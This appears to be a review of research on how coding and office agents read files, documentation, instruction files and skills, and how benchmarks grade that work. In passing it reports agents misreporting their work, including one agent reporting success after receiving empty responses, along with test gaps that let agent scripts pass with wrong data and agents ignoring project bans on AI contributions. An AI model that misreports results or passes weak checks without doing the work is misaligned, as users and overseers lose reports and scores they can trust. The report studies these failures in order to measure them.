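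The pattern "read without acting, act without reading" may not hold for agents in general, because the models tested were mostly small or old and the type of task probably matters a great deal. An agent can write a passable summary of a folder from its filenames and introduction, but it can't get an exact Treasury balance that way. Apart from Grok's 36 early answers, *TreasuryQA Bench* reports no comparable habit of answering before reading. Agents may be most likely to skip the records when they can produce a plausible result without them, which is also when a manager is least likely to notice.

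### Work that the score leaves out

A grader who checks only the final number can't tell how the agent got it. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that tests of office work often grade only part of the work they assign. They want designers to state what kind of work each benchmark represents, the conditions it is done under, what it must leave for the next person, and which part of that the score covers.

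If the score ignores something that the task or the benchmark's own claims require, the omission is an evaluation gap. If the score ignores something that only the wider job would require, such as a manager's signature on the finished report, the omission is a scope boundary, and the score remains valid for its narrower claim.

One OfficeQA Pro question asks for the inflation-adjusted difference between US defence spending in 1940 and 1953. The agent needs 24 monthly figures from the bulletins and a price index from a named source, but the grader checks only the final number. Databricks presents the benchmark as a test of reasoning grounded in documents. Hua and colleagues reply that a correct number doesn't show that the agent used those documents, since the agent could have recalled it from memory.

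Hua and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work. One task has the agent write a script that uploads a supplied list of users to a storage service. The tests check that the script runs and that a file in the right format arrives, but never compare the file with the list. Hua and colleagues wrote one script that uploaded five made-up users, one that uploaded only the first row, and one that scrambled every email address, and all three passed. Adding a single check made all three fail, while the correct solution still passed.

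They then read the test code for all 25 public tasks of this type and found that in 13 of them an agent could alter data from the source and still pass. They confirmed this for two of the 13 by running scripts. They didn't count how many real submissions had passed with wrong data, so the audit doesn't show how often agents do this.

A defender of OfficeQA Pro could reply that an exact answer is good indirect evidence of how the agent got it. Without documents, models answered under 3% of the questions correctly, so memory can explain few of the correct answers. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, only 2% of correct answers came from outside the archive or from no visible source, which supports the same conclusion. Exact answers are also easy to grade, and Databricks argues that many companies need them, since an invoice number that is off by one can do serious damage. Databricks also criticizes GDPval,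 a test of professional tasks that Hua and colleagues examine too, because it supplies just the documents each task needs and so can't measure whether an agent would have found them.

Hua and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that a test of one component, such as retrieval, is enough when its makers claim to test only that component. On that view, a high score on OfficeQA Pro supports the claim that an agent can retrieve figures from an archive, but not that it can do an analyst's job.

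The reply works less well for APEX-SWE, because a narrow check matters more when it is easy to pass without doing the work. An agent can easily produce a file that merely exists and has the right columns, but it would struggle to get a number right to the nearest cent by accident.

Even exact figures must be checkable later. Agents in *TreasuryQA Bench* are told to name the files they used, but the benchmark grades only the number, so it also has a gap under Hua and colleagues' rule. A reply with the right balance and a nonexistent source would pass, and an auditor would have to redo the search. MADQA collects both the answer and the pages but scores them separately, so an answer can count as correct when its citations are wrong. Counting an answer as correct only when its citations are also right would require no new annotation.

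## ContextBench and whether coding agents open the relevant files

A coding agent works from a repository, the folder that holds a program's source code, tests and documentation. In SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for such agents, the agent receives a repository and an issue (usually a bug report) and writes a patch, a set of edits to fix it. The patch passes if the project's tests pass. The score does not measure what the agent read, as with a Treasury question graded only on its final figure.

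### Why a passing patch is weak evidence of reading

An agent may have memorized the fix for a task. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this on SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked set of 500 tasks. It gave models a task's identifier and part of the issue, then the rest of the issue in stages, but no access to the repository. Every model produced specific details that weren't in the prompt on more than 65% of the tasks. Some of these details were only the name of a file to change, which a model might infer from the issue and general knowledge of the project. But on more than 18% of the tasks, the model reproduced part of the real patch or its tests.

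Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories without changing what the programs did. They renamed classes and files (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered functions, rewrote code near the bug and reworded the issue. Pass@1 fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. On tasks newer than the models, the same disguise made agents work longer but didn't lower their scores, so the drop on the older tasks probably comes from lost familiarity rather than harder code.

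An agent may also need to read very little of the repository. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved. That is often reasonable, since more than 80% of the tasks require edits to a single file.

To test how agents perform when a fix requires wider reading, they rearranged the repositories to spread the relevant facts across more files. The average number of files that eight models opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2, and their average success rate fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. The rearranged code included decoy files and chains of four intermediate files between a program and its libraries. Few real projects are built like that, so the drop probably overstates how much agents struggle with ordinary code that spans many files.

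### How ContextBench marks the code a task needs

Researchers at Nanjing University and University College London released *ContextBench* in February 2026. It grades what the agent looked at as well as whether the patch works. Its 1,136 tasks come from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. The researchers took them from SWE-bench Verified and three similar benchmarks, favouring tasks that few agents had solved and those whose fixes touched many widely separated parts of a program.

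For each task, experienced developers marked the gold context, the code an agent needs to fix the issue. An annotator started from the known fix and traced its connections, such as the functions the changed lines call and the classes they depend on. This took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5 then received only the marked code and had five attempts at a patch. If at least one passed the tests, the builders considered the marked code sufficient, and a second annotator removed anything that seemed redundant.

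If all five attempts failed, two more annotators marked the task afresh, and the three then agreed on a final version. A hard task could therefore enter the benchmark without ever passing the sufficiency check. Even a pass is not conclusive evidence that the marked context was sufficient, because the fix might have been in GPT-5's training data. A control run without the documents would have helped test for this. *VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark about security flaws, included such a control. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27.0% of attempts when given only the change that introduced it, and in 75.1% when also given the gold context.

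A ContextBench task has on average about four gold files, containing 20 marked functions or classes and 460 marked lines. While the agent works, the harness logs each piece of code the agent displays, with the file path and line numbers. When the agent tries to submit its patch, the harness blocks the submission until the agent lists the code it used to write the patch. The list must give exact line ranges and leave out tests and documentation.

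### Recall and precision

ContextBench scores recall (the share of the gold context that the agent opened) and precision (the share of the code the agent opened that is in the gold context), as MADQA does for cited pages. If a fix needs five files and an agent opens ten, including four of the five, its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/10, or 40%.

Now suppose the agent lists only three files when it submits, all of them gold. The list has 60% recall and 100% precision. The agent saw four gold files but listed only three, so it dropped a quarter of the relevant files it had found. ContextBench calls this loss the usage drop.

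The benchmark calculates these measures for files, blocks (whole functions or classes) and lines. File scores are the most generous, because an agent gets credit for a 2,000-line file after looking at 20 lines. The finer levels matter because an agent can open the right file and still miss code it needs. In one failed run, an agent trying to fix a bug in Requests, a Python library for web requests, opened the right file and read two methods of a class, but not the one that creates new objects. It then passed the class a kind of input the class couldn't accept, and the patch broke 26 tests.

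### Results by model and by harness

ContextBench tested four models on 500 of its tasks, using mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness. The recall and precision figures are for the code that the agents declared at the end.

| Model | Issues fixed | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Usage drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 72.0% | 66.5% | 58.8% | 37.4% | 19.6% |
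| GPT-5 | 47.2% | 68.2% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 17.9% |
| Devstral 2 | 40.2% | 66.0% | 69.3% | 40.4% | 48.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.4% | 58.7% | 75.2% | 31.3% | 52.9% | 43.1% |

Models with higher file recall fixed more issues, though four models are too few to establish a pattern. In ContextBench's own results, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 had higher precision than recall for files, blocks and lines, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that all the models favour recall over precision.

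They then ran GPT-5 in five harnesses:

| Harness | How it finds code | Issues fixed | File recall | File precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Basic terminal commands | 47.2% | 68.2% | 70.9% |
| SWE-agent | Special tools for browsing files | 49.0% | 72.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenHands | Special tools for browsing files | 49.0% | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| Prometheus | A graph of the repository's structure | 51.2% | 71.7% | 33.6% |
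| Agentless | Search by meaning | 45.2% | 60.9% | 35.2% |

More elaborate harnesses did not reliably improve retrieval. Three raised file recall by three to five points but lowered precision by much more, and Agentless did worse on both. ContextBench suggests that harness designers are over-engineering.

That conclusion depends on how much an unneeded file matters. Prometheus had the lowest precision and fixed the most issues, while the two harnesses with the lowest recall fixed the fewest, so missing a file may well do more harm than opening an extra one. But the differences in issues fixed are small enough to be mostly due to chance, so these runs are also weak evidence for the elaborate harnesses.

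Results for a newer model are similar. In *CODA-BENCH* (2026), where agents have to find data files among hundreds before analysing them, GPT-5.5 scored 61.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 59.7% in OpenHands. Claude models did slightly better in Anthropic's own harness than in mini-SWE-agent.

ContextBench's public leaderboard still listed only the original four models in March 2026, and all four are now well behind the best. Testing newer models is complicated because they may have trained on the tasks and the gold context, which are both available for download from the project's repository, EuniAI's *ContextBench*.

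### Code that agents inspect but do not declare

The usage drop in ContextBench is the gap between the code an agent displayed and the code it listed afterwards in its own account of its work. The ContextBench paper treats this drop as a sign that agents find relevant code and then fail to use it, but an agent could rely on a function without listing it.

Li, Jiang and colleagues found a wider gap in newer models. They gave seven models a repository and a change that had introduced a security flaw, and asked each for a verdict and the code that supported it. GPT-5.5 viewed 73.1% of the gold code at block level and cited 36.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro viewed 81.4% and cited 13.6%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next viewed 86.3% and cited 12.9%.

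Gemini 3.1 Pro may have cited little because it writes short reports, not because it understood little. Its citations were the most precise of any model's, and it judged 74.8% of the changes correctly, close to GPT-5.5's 76.6%. Those verdicts are not a firm test of understanding, though, because every change in the set introduced a flaw, so an agent that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100%. Even if the model understood the code, a short evidence list means a security reviewer has to find the missing code again to check the verdict.

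A ContextBench trace shows a clearer case of an agent not using evidence it had seen. An agent in OpenHands had to fix a time-zone bug in Django, a web framework that works with several kinds of database. It searched for the name of a function that only the MySQL code uses, so it found only that code. It fixed only the MySQL code, although a directory listing had shown it the SQLite and Oracle folders and it had reproduced the bug in SQLite.

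### Whether there is one right set of files

Recall is a fair measure only if an agent needs the gold files, but programmers can often fix a bug in several ways, which might require different files. ContextBench tested this on 82 tasks with at least two working patches each. It traced a gold context from each patch and compared the contexts using Jaccard similarity, the amount of code in both divided by the amount in either. The similarity averaged 0.95, so the gold context barely depended on which patch was used.

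This is reassuring about small differences between patches, but the builders had chosen patches that were equivalent in meaning, which naturally lead back to the same code. The check doesn't cover an agent that fixes the problem in another part of the program, where a single gold context would be most misleading.

It also doesn't cover different ways of learning the same fact. An annotator reads a function to find out what it returns, but an agent can run the function, read its tests or remember it from training, and may then write a correct patch without opening the file. All three lower recall equally, though this report counts only remembering from training as a failure to read.

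Researchers could find out which files agents need to read by hiding one gold file at a time from the agent's reading tools, while leaving it in place so that the program still runs. If agents fixed the issue just as often, they didn't need to read that file. Researchers could also build the reference from what successful agents used. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) describes a benchmark called SWE-Explore that does this by marking the lines that successful runs drew on. Its reference won't cover a good approach that no agent has tried.

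Low precision should be read even more cautiously than low recall. An agent can't know whether a file is relevant before opening it, and ContextBench acknowledges that code outside the gold context may be helpful. Low precision for declared code is more informative, because the agent has already had a chance to sort through what it found.

### Finding files before editing begins

Qin and Xie's own benchmark, released in July 2026, leaves out the patch altogether. A search tool receives a request and ranks the files in the repository that an agent should read next. There are 345 tasks with files to find, in four kinds:

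| The request contains | The tool should find | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A description of a code change | The related tests | 106 |
| A reviewer's comment on one file | Other files needed to respond to it | 80 |
| The output of a failing test | The source file that causes the failure | 101 |
| One edit | Other files that the edit affects | 58 |

The file that most resembles the request is often the wrong one. For example, the output of a failing test includes the test's name, but the fault is in a source file that may not appear in the output. The best tool overall, which compares texts by meaning, placed 70.3% of the gold files among its first 20 results. For failing tests, a tool that uses the repository's structure did better, placing 83.7% there.

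Agents that could search for themselves also often missed the relevant files. On 287 of the tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent opened none of the gold files in 27.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.3% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4-mini, in another harness, opened none in 35.2%. Missing every gold file is a worse failure than a recall of 80%, though some of the agents may have found useful files that nobody had marked.

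A small experiment suggests that agents sometimes stop searching too soon. Qin and Xie ran GPT-5.5 on 45 tasks with limited search tools and varied the files it was given at the start. With no starting files, it made 3.7 tool calls on average and reached a gold file in 51% of tasks. With randomly chosen irrelevant files, it made 8.5 calls and reached one in 73%. The irrelevant files contained no answer, so the gain probably came from the extra searching. Starting with files from the search tools raised the figure to 76–80%, with fewer calls. Each condition had only one run per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

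The benchmark also has 82 cases in which the right response is to return nothing. In 32 of them, the request belongs to a different repository. The other 50 are real issues whose cause lay outside the repository. For example, a user of pytest, a testing tool for Python, reported a crash on Windows that came from Python itself. An agent that can't recognise such a case may edit a program that has nothing wrong with it.

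Qin and Xie had three search tools return nothing if the best match scored below a threshold. A word-matching tool rejected all 32 requests from the wrong repository but only 34% of the 50 real issues. When the researchers set the threshold using only real issues, the tool handled 29.4% of requests correctly, compared with 49.9% when it always returned something, because it rejected many requests that did have an answer. The agents did not attempt these 82 cases. They might do better, since an agent can read the pytest report and notice that the user suspected Python.

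A ranking of files is also weak evidence of how well an agent reads within them. In the tasks with marked lines, the relevant passage typically took up less than 5% of its file. But choosing whole files may be enough when the model can read them all. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) reports that agents fixed more issues when they picked whole files, and GPT-5.6 picked only 1.7 files on average.

### What agents read in real coding sessions

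*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 sessions that developers had shared from their own work. Unlike these sessions, benchmark tasks always give the agent something to find. The study counted how often agents used documentation rather than source code. Agents touched at least one document, including by writing to it, in 316 sessions (56.7%), and read or searched documentation in 286 (51%).

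| Agent | Sessions that touched documentation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 238 of 380 | 62.6% |
| OpenCode | 45 of 99 | 45.5% |
| Codex | 16 of 43 | 37.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 9 of 12 | 75.0% |
| Cursor | 0 of 11 | 0% |

These shares don't show that Claude Code is more likely than Codex to read documentation on the same task. With 43 sessions, the true figure for Codex could be anywhere from 24% to 52%. The agents also had different users and tasks, and some agents' logs are harder to analyze. One agent did nearly all its file work through terminal commands, and Gao and Chen found no documentation use by it until they wrote software to extract file names from those commands. They also oversampled less common agents, so the overall 56.7% doesn't represent typical use. These sessions have no gold context, and in some of them the agent may not have needed a document.

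Agents' behavior after reading a document is harder to interpret. Of the 1,328 times an agent read a document, it read another one next 27.0% of the time and edited code next only three times. Agents edited code within three steps of reading a document 23.2% of the time, compared with 22.1% at other points in the same sessions. When Gao and Chen adjusted for the stage of the work, code edits were somewhat more likely after reading, so they leave open whether reading a document leads agents to edit code.

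Agents ran tests within three steps of 0.5% of consultations, compared with 2.2% elsewhere, and the difference remained after the adjustment. Gao and Chen also saw no agent explicitly check its code against a document. But the logs wouldn't show a comparison made in an agent's reasoning, and a document may shape an edit many steps later, so the study can't show that agents ignored what they read. It does suggest that they seldom turn to documentation when stuck, since reading it was their first response to only 5.4% of 2,034 failures.

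Most of the documents were not traditional manuals. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md were the largest group, at 35.4% of the interactions. This figure understates how often agents see them, because a harness can load an instruction file at the start of a session without the agent opening it. Plans and notes that agents keep for their own use made up 25.1%, though that figure relies on a language model's labels, which no person checked. API references, which describe a program's functions for other programmers, accounted for 1.3%.

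## AGENTS.md files and whether repository instructions change what agents do

Coding agents seldom look up a project's documentation, but they usually receive its instruction file automatically. This file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is written for coding agents and kept in the repository's top folder. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md when a session starts and, since September 2026, also supports AGENTS.md. So if an agent breaks a rule in the file, it isn't because the agent failed to find the rule, unless the harness truncated the text.

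*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026 and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of them. Among the projects with these files, the median length was 818 words. On average, about half of a project's statements were rules, and the rest were descriptions of the project or references such as commands and links. Roughly three-quarters of projects had rules about code conventions, and about half had a rule about checking work before declaring it done. These shares are rough, because a language model sorted the statements and a human reviewer often disagreed with its choice of topic. Three-quarters of the instructions came without a reason.

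Developers often have an agent write the first draft of a repository's instructions. Zarzycki found that 15.8% of projects' instructions carried the signature of an automatic generator, mostly Claude Code's `/init` command, but many other tools leave no signature. People or agents had later edited about four in five of these.

Agents rarely look for repository rules that the harness doesn't load. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects that restrict contributions made with AI. The policies were in files that the harness does not load, and agents opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs.

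### Success rates with and without a file

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help agents complete tasks. The developers of the projects in SWE-bench had not written such files, so the researchers built CTXBENCH (unrelated to ContextBench), which has 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written them.

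Each task comes from a real change to one of the projects. Many of these changes had poor descriptions and no tests, so an agent wrote a standard description and new hidden tests. The tests had to fail on the old code and pass on the developers' solution. The researchers read every task and loosened the tests for 25 of them, for example where a test required an exact error message.

Four agents attempted each task once with no instruction file, once with a file that the agent's own setup command generated, and once with the developers' file.

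| Agent | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with no file. The developers' files beat the model-written ones (p = 0.038), but that was one of four comparisons, so the evidence is modest. On 300 SWE-bench tasks, model-written files lowered the average success rate by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance.

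The experiment could also have missed a small benefit. The developers' files raised the average by 2.4 points, and 138 tasks with one attempt each are too few to tell whether a gain of that size is real.

The increase in cost was clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on CTXBENCH, and developer-written files raised it by about 19%. Agents also took more steps.

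Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment with newer models, using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The 17 tasks came from three Python projects, one of which, the compiler opshin, is also in CTXBENCH. The agents received either no project guidance, the whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, or a hint to consult a folder of topic pages when needed. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each condition.

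| Agent | No guidance | AGENTS.md in prompt | Topic pages on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (15 tasks) | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex (17 tasks) | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Khatri concludes that any effect on success is smaller than 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. Those bounds deserve little weight, because the study design missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time in Khatri's simulation. Agents nearly always passed or nearly always failed most tasks, so guidance could change the result on few of them. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

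### What agents did with the instructions

In traces from CTXBENCH and SWE-bench, agents with an instruction file ran more tests, searched more, read more files and used project-specific tools more than they did on the same tasks without one. Inattention to the files therefore doesn't explain the flat success rates.

Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. The gap is partly due to differences between projects, since a project that mentions uv is probably set up to use it. The comparisons on the same tasks are better evidence that the instructions changed agents' behaviour.

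This also helps explain why cost rose and success didn't. An instruction to run the tests or use a particular tool gives the agent more to do. GPT-5.2 produced about 20% more reasoning text when it had the developers' file. When the researchers removed the sections on testing from model-written files, GPT-5.2's average cost on CTXBENCH fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success. The extra testing evidently added work but seldom turned a failed patch into a working one.

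Eight of the 12 developer-written instruction files included an overview of the project's structure, but agents took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing as they did without the instructions. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly longer with an instruction file. It ran several commands to find the instruction file and then read it, sometimes repeatedly, though the full text was already in its context window.

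Khatri's traces also show a change in behaviour without a change in results. The AGENTS.md for opshin warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times when the file was in its prompt, and 1.67 times when it could consult the same text on demand. Its average time per attempt fell by about a quarter, but it solved no more tasks overall. The counts come from only four tasks, one of which showed a slight reverse effect, so the pattern is only suggestive.

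The warning probably saved time because it was an instruction to do less. Khatri cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues in which agents with an AGENTS.md finished sooner, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. Both findings could be right if the files contained different instructions.

Traces of tool use still cover only a few of the rules in a file. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades each rule separately. It has 217 coding tasks in three harnesses, with 7,098 yes-or-no checks, about 33 per task. A check might test whether the agent followed the project's naming convention or sorted its imports as required. Three models judged each check from the complete trace, so an agent could fail for breaking a rule on the way to a correct result.

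Claude Opus 4.5 did best, passing 85.6% of checks on average and every applicable check in 28.1% of runs. The other seven models passed about 80–84% of checks but passed every applicable one in only 10–18% of runs. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

The strict scores are probably somewhat too low. A human audit found that fewer than 5% of the checks were ambiguous or otherwise faulty. But with 33 checks per task, even a 4% fault rate would put about one bad check in each task. The scores also cover much more than instruction files. Only 117 of the tasks include such a file, and many checks concern the user's request, the harness's instructions or the correct use of tools.

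Ding and colleagues also built 32 tasks in which two sources of instructions contradict each other. When the user's request conflicted with the instruction file, every model followed the user in at least two-thirds of cases, and Doubao-Seed-1.8 did so in 95.7%. Models also usually followed the system prompt over the file. Many developers would want this, since a specific request may be a deliberate exception to the file. An agent can therefore read and understand a rule but break it for a good reason, so a fair compliance test has to leave out such conflicts, as OctoBench's main set does.

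Some rules had almost no effect even when the prompt quoted them. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, some projects banned AI contributions, so the agent should have refused the task. No agent refused when the policy was only in the repository. When the prompt quoted the ban, GPT-5.5 refused in 10% of runs and the other three agents still never refused. Quoting a rule that required disclosure of AI use worked much better, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 complying in 77% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 76%. This fits the pattern in office work, where agents carried out required actions more reliably than they respected prohibitions. However, the ban also conflicted with the user's direct request for code.

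### Rules in real projects

Benchmark designers choose rules that are easy to check. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from 621 versions of instruction files in real projects and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made while those files were in effect.

A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files and classified 44% of them as explicit requests for a concrete action that could be checked from the commit. In a hand-checked sample, the share was closer to 28%. Some clear instructions can't be checked this way. For example, an agent told to "run the linter", a program that looks for mistakes in code, may do so without leaving any evidence in the commit, so only a trace could show whether the agent ran it.

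The researchers then had a model write a small program to check compliance with each instruction, and got acceptable programs for 4,123 of them. Agents followed these instructions more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or almost never.

Part of that division comes from small samples. About a quarter of the instructions analyzed had only one relevant commit, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. The checking programs also tended to look for violations and report compliance when they found none. To limit this, Voria and colleagues tested each rule only on commits that changed the kinds of file it covered.

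A high compliance rate would still not show that the instruction file influenced the commits. They come from ordinary work, so there is no matching set made without the file to compare them with. A rule as arbitrary as McMillan's marker comment would avoid this problem.

### When documentation repeats what the agent can see

An agent may also read and follow an instruction file but gain nothing because the same information is available elsewhere. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by generating instruction files with a model and then deleting all other documentation, including README files and examples. The three agents they tested then did 2.7% better on average with a model-written file than without one. The model-written files also outperformed the developers' files, reversing the earlier result.

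This supports the idea that model-written files mostly repeat existing documentation, but it is weak evidence by itself. The gain is about as small as the one from developers' files, which the main experiment couldn't distinguish from chance.

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026) gives a clearer demonstration with a small program that decides who may do what. Its `is_allowed` method goes through a list of rules in the order given and returns the first match. But the intended behaviour, or contract, can't be inferred from what the code does. The program should consider rules by priority, and if two rules have equal priority, one that denies access should override one that allows it.

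The agent has to add a `resolve` method that follows the contract. If two rules of equal priority apply to the same person and the one allowing access is listed first, a method that copies the logic of `is_allowed` will let the person in, but the contract requires the program to refuse.

A small Gemini model, Flash-Lite, failed all three attempts when it had only the code and succeeded in all three when it also had a description of the contract. The result was the same on two other hand-made programs with hidden contracts. A description that only restated what the code did made no difference.

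Arman and Molybog also gave the model documentation from OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation for coding agents. OpenWiki correctly documented that the program handled rules in their listed order and didn't use priority. The model failed all four attempts with this documentation, but again got a perfect score with the description of the contract. An automatic generator can describe what code does, but it can't supply an intention that the code doesn't express, and neither can a model that drafts an AGENTS.md by reading the repository.

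The example shows that documentation can be decisive, but not how often real tasks depend on a hidden contract, because the researchers designed these programs to depend on one. A stronger model might also guess part of the answer, since access control systems commonly let denials override permissions.

A second experiment varied whether a model could see the source code. For eleven modules from a real Python project, the model had to fix an issue and write out the whole file. When it was given only the issue, its code passed 8% of the tests on average. Adding a detailed description of the missing file raised this to 71%.

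The benefit disappeared when the source was available. On 58 tasks from another benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 with the issue alone and 29 when it also had a short description of the relevant file. On 15 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9 with the issue alone, 8 with a short description and 4 with a full-length one. Arman and Molybog suggest that a full description makes the agent more likely to rewrite a file that needs only a small edit.

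They also report a positive control, meant to show that their test could detect a real improvement. Adding a kind of context that had helped in earlier research raised the number of solved tasks from 14 to 15 out of 29. One extra task is weak evidence that the test works, and the researchers rightly dismiss a gain of the same size from their own descriptions. The test might therefore have missed a modest benefit, although results were worse with documentation in most of their comparisons.

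Khatri offers another explanation for flat results: agents fail for lack of skill rather than knowledge. In one task, the agent should have renewed a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri examined four such near misses and found none that supplying a missing fact would have fixed. In at least one, though, the agent missed the exact behaviour required, which a document written for that task could have stated even if a general guide to the project wouldn't.

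### Interfaces newer than the model

Prior knowledge can make documentation redundant too. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 office tasks in copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file service Box and the project tracker Linear. The agents wrote code that called each service's API, the commands programs use to control it. They received either no API documentation, the documentation for the service they needed, or the documentation for all four. Any documentation was in the prompt, so again the agents didn't have to find it.

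Without documentation, the models passed about 60% of tasks on average, using prior knowledge and trial and error. Giving them the relevant documentation raised this by 7.0 points. The gain was 14.0 points for Box but only 0.5 for Slack, and the Slack gain could be due to chance.

Box introduced its Hubs feature in July 2025, too late for most of the models to have learned about it in training. Documentation raised scores, which included partial credit, by 19.0 points out of 100 on the 13 tasks that used Hubs, compared with 3.4 points on the 35 other Box tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 31.9 points on the Hubs tasks and nothing on the rest.

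In one Hub task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to gather research files into a hub. Without documentation, it tried an older feature called Collections, got empty responses and then reported success. With the documentation, it used the right commands and completed the task.

The Hub tasks had a lower average starting score than other Box tasks (54.1 compared with 73.1), so they had more room for improvement. That might account for some of the difference, but DeepSeek V3.2's results are hard to explain without prior knowledge. Averaging over all four services would have hidden most of this effect.

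### What an unchanged success rate can mean

If adding an AGENTS.md file leaves the success rate unchanged, the agent may not have received the text, may have ignored it, or may have followed instructions that matched what it would have done anyway. The instructions may also have changed its work in ways the tests don't measure. To tell these apart, a researcher can run the same tasks with and without the file and check each time whether the agent followed a particular rule.

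| Explanation | Did the text reach the model? | How often agents follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unread | No | About equally often with and without the file |
| Ignored | Yes | Rarely, with or without the file |
| Redundant | Yes | Often, with or without the file |
| Followed, but outside what the tests measure | Yes | Much more often with the file |

The first question can be answered from the trace, and the second by checking each rule separately. Claude Code's behaviour on opshin belongs in the last row, because the warning apparently reduced the number of slow test runs but the hidden tests examined only the finished code. In most runs the agents didn't read the ban on AI contributions, and they almost entirely ignored it when it was quoted in the prompt. The commits in Voria and colleagues' study can't be assigned to one of the last two rows, because nobody knows what the agents would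 have done without the file.

The last row may describe a large share of real instruction files. CTXBENCH's hidden tests are meant to accept any code that solves the problem, so following naming and formatting rules doesn't raise an agent's score. The project's maintainers, however, might reject a patch that ignores those rules. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise developers to use instruction files for unusual requirements that the README doesn't already cover.

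## Skill files that an agent must choose to open

An instruction file takes up room in the context window in every session, even when most of it is irrelevant to the task. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of work, such as checking citations or analysing microscope images. It takes up less room because the agent sees only a short description until it chooses to open the rest.

A skill loads in stages. At the start of a session, the harness gives the model the name and description of every installed skill, at about 100 tokens each. If the model decides that a description fits the task, it opens that skill's main file, SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. It can then open any scripts, templates or reference files in the folder as needed. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives these sizes. At these sizes, a library of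 100 skills uses about 10,000 tokens at the start, and loading all 100 main files could use up to 500,000.

Benchmarks can measure whether an agent chooses to open a skill file, because the instructions reach the model only if the agent opens the file, and the trace records that action. An agent makes no such choice with an AGENTS.md file. Counts of opened skills still need careful interpretation, since an agent may open a skill and ignore it, or leave it unopened because it already knows how to do the job.

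### SkillBuffBench and the loss in discovery

If an agent with a library of skills does badly, the instructions may be poor or the agent may never have opened them. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment to distinguish these causes. They published the design in November 2026 while the runs were still in progress, so there are no results yet.

Each agent attempts each task with no skill, with a skill that a person picked for the task, and with an installed library from which it must choose. The request is the same each time and never names a skill. Two subtractions then split the result:

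- picked skill minus no skill = the value of the skill's content
- library minus picked skill = what the agent loses in discovery

Here are made-up scores for two agents:

| | No skill | Picked skill | Library | Value of content | Change in discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 60% | 48% | +20 points | −12 points |
| Agent B | 40% | 50% | 48% | +10 points | −2 points |

Both agents score 48% with the library, so they would look equal in a test with only that condition. But Agent A gains 8 of the 20 points that the skill can add, while Agent B gains 8 of 10. Better selection could add up to 12 points to Agent A's score but at most 2 to Agent B's. To improve much more, Agent B needs better instructions or needs to follow them better.

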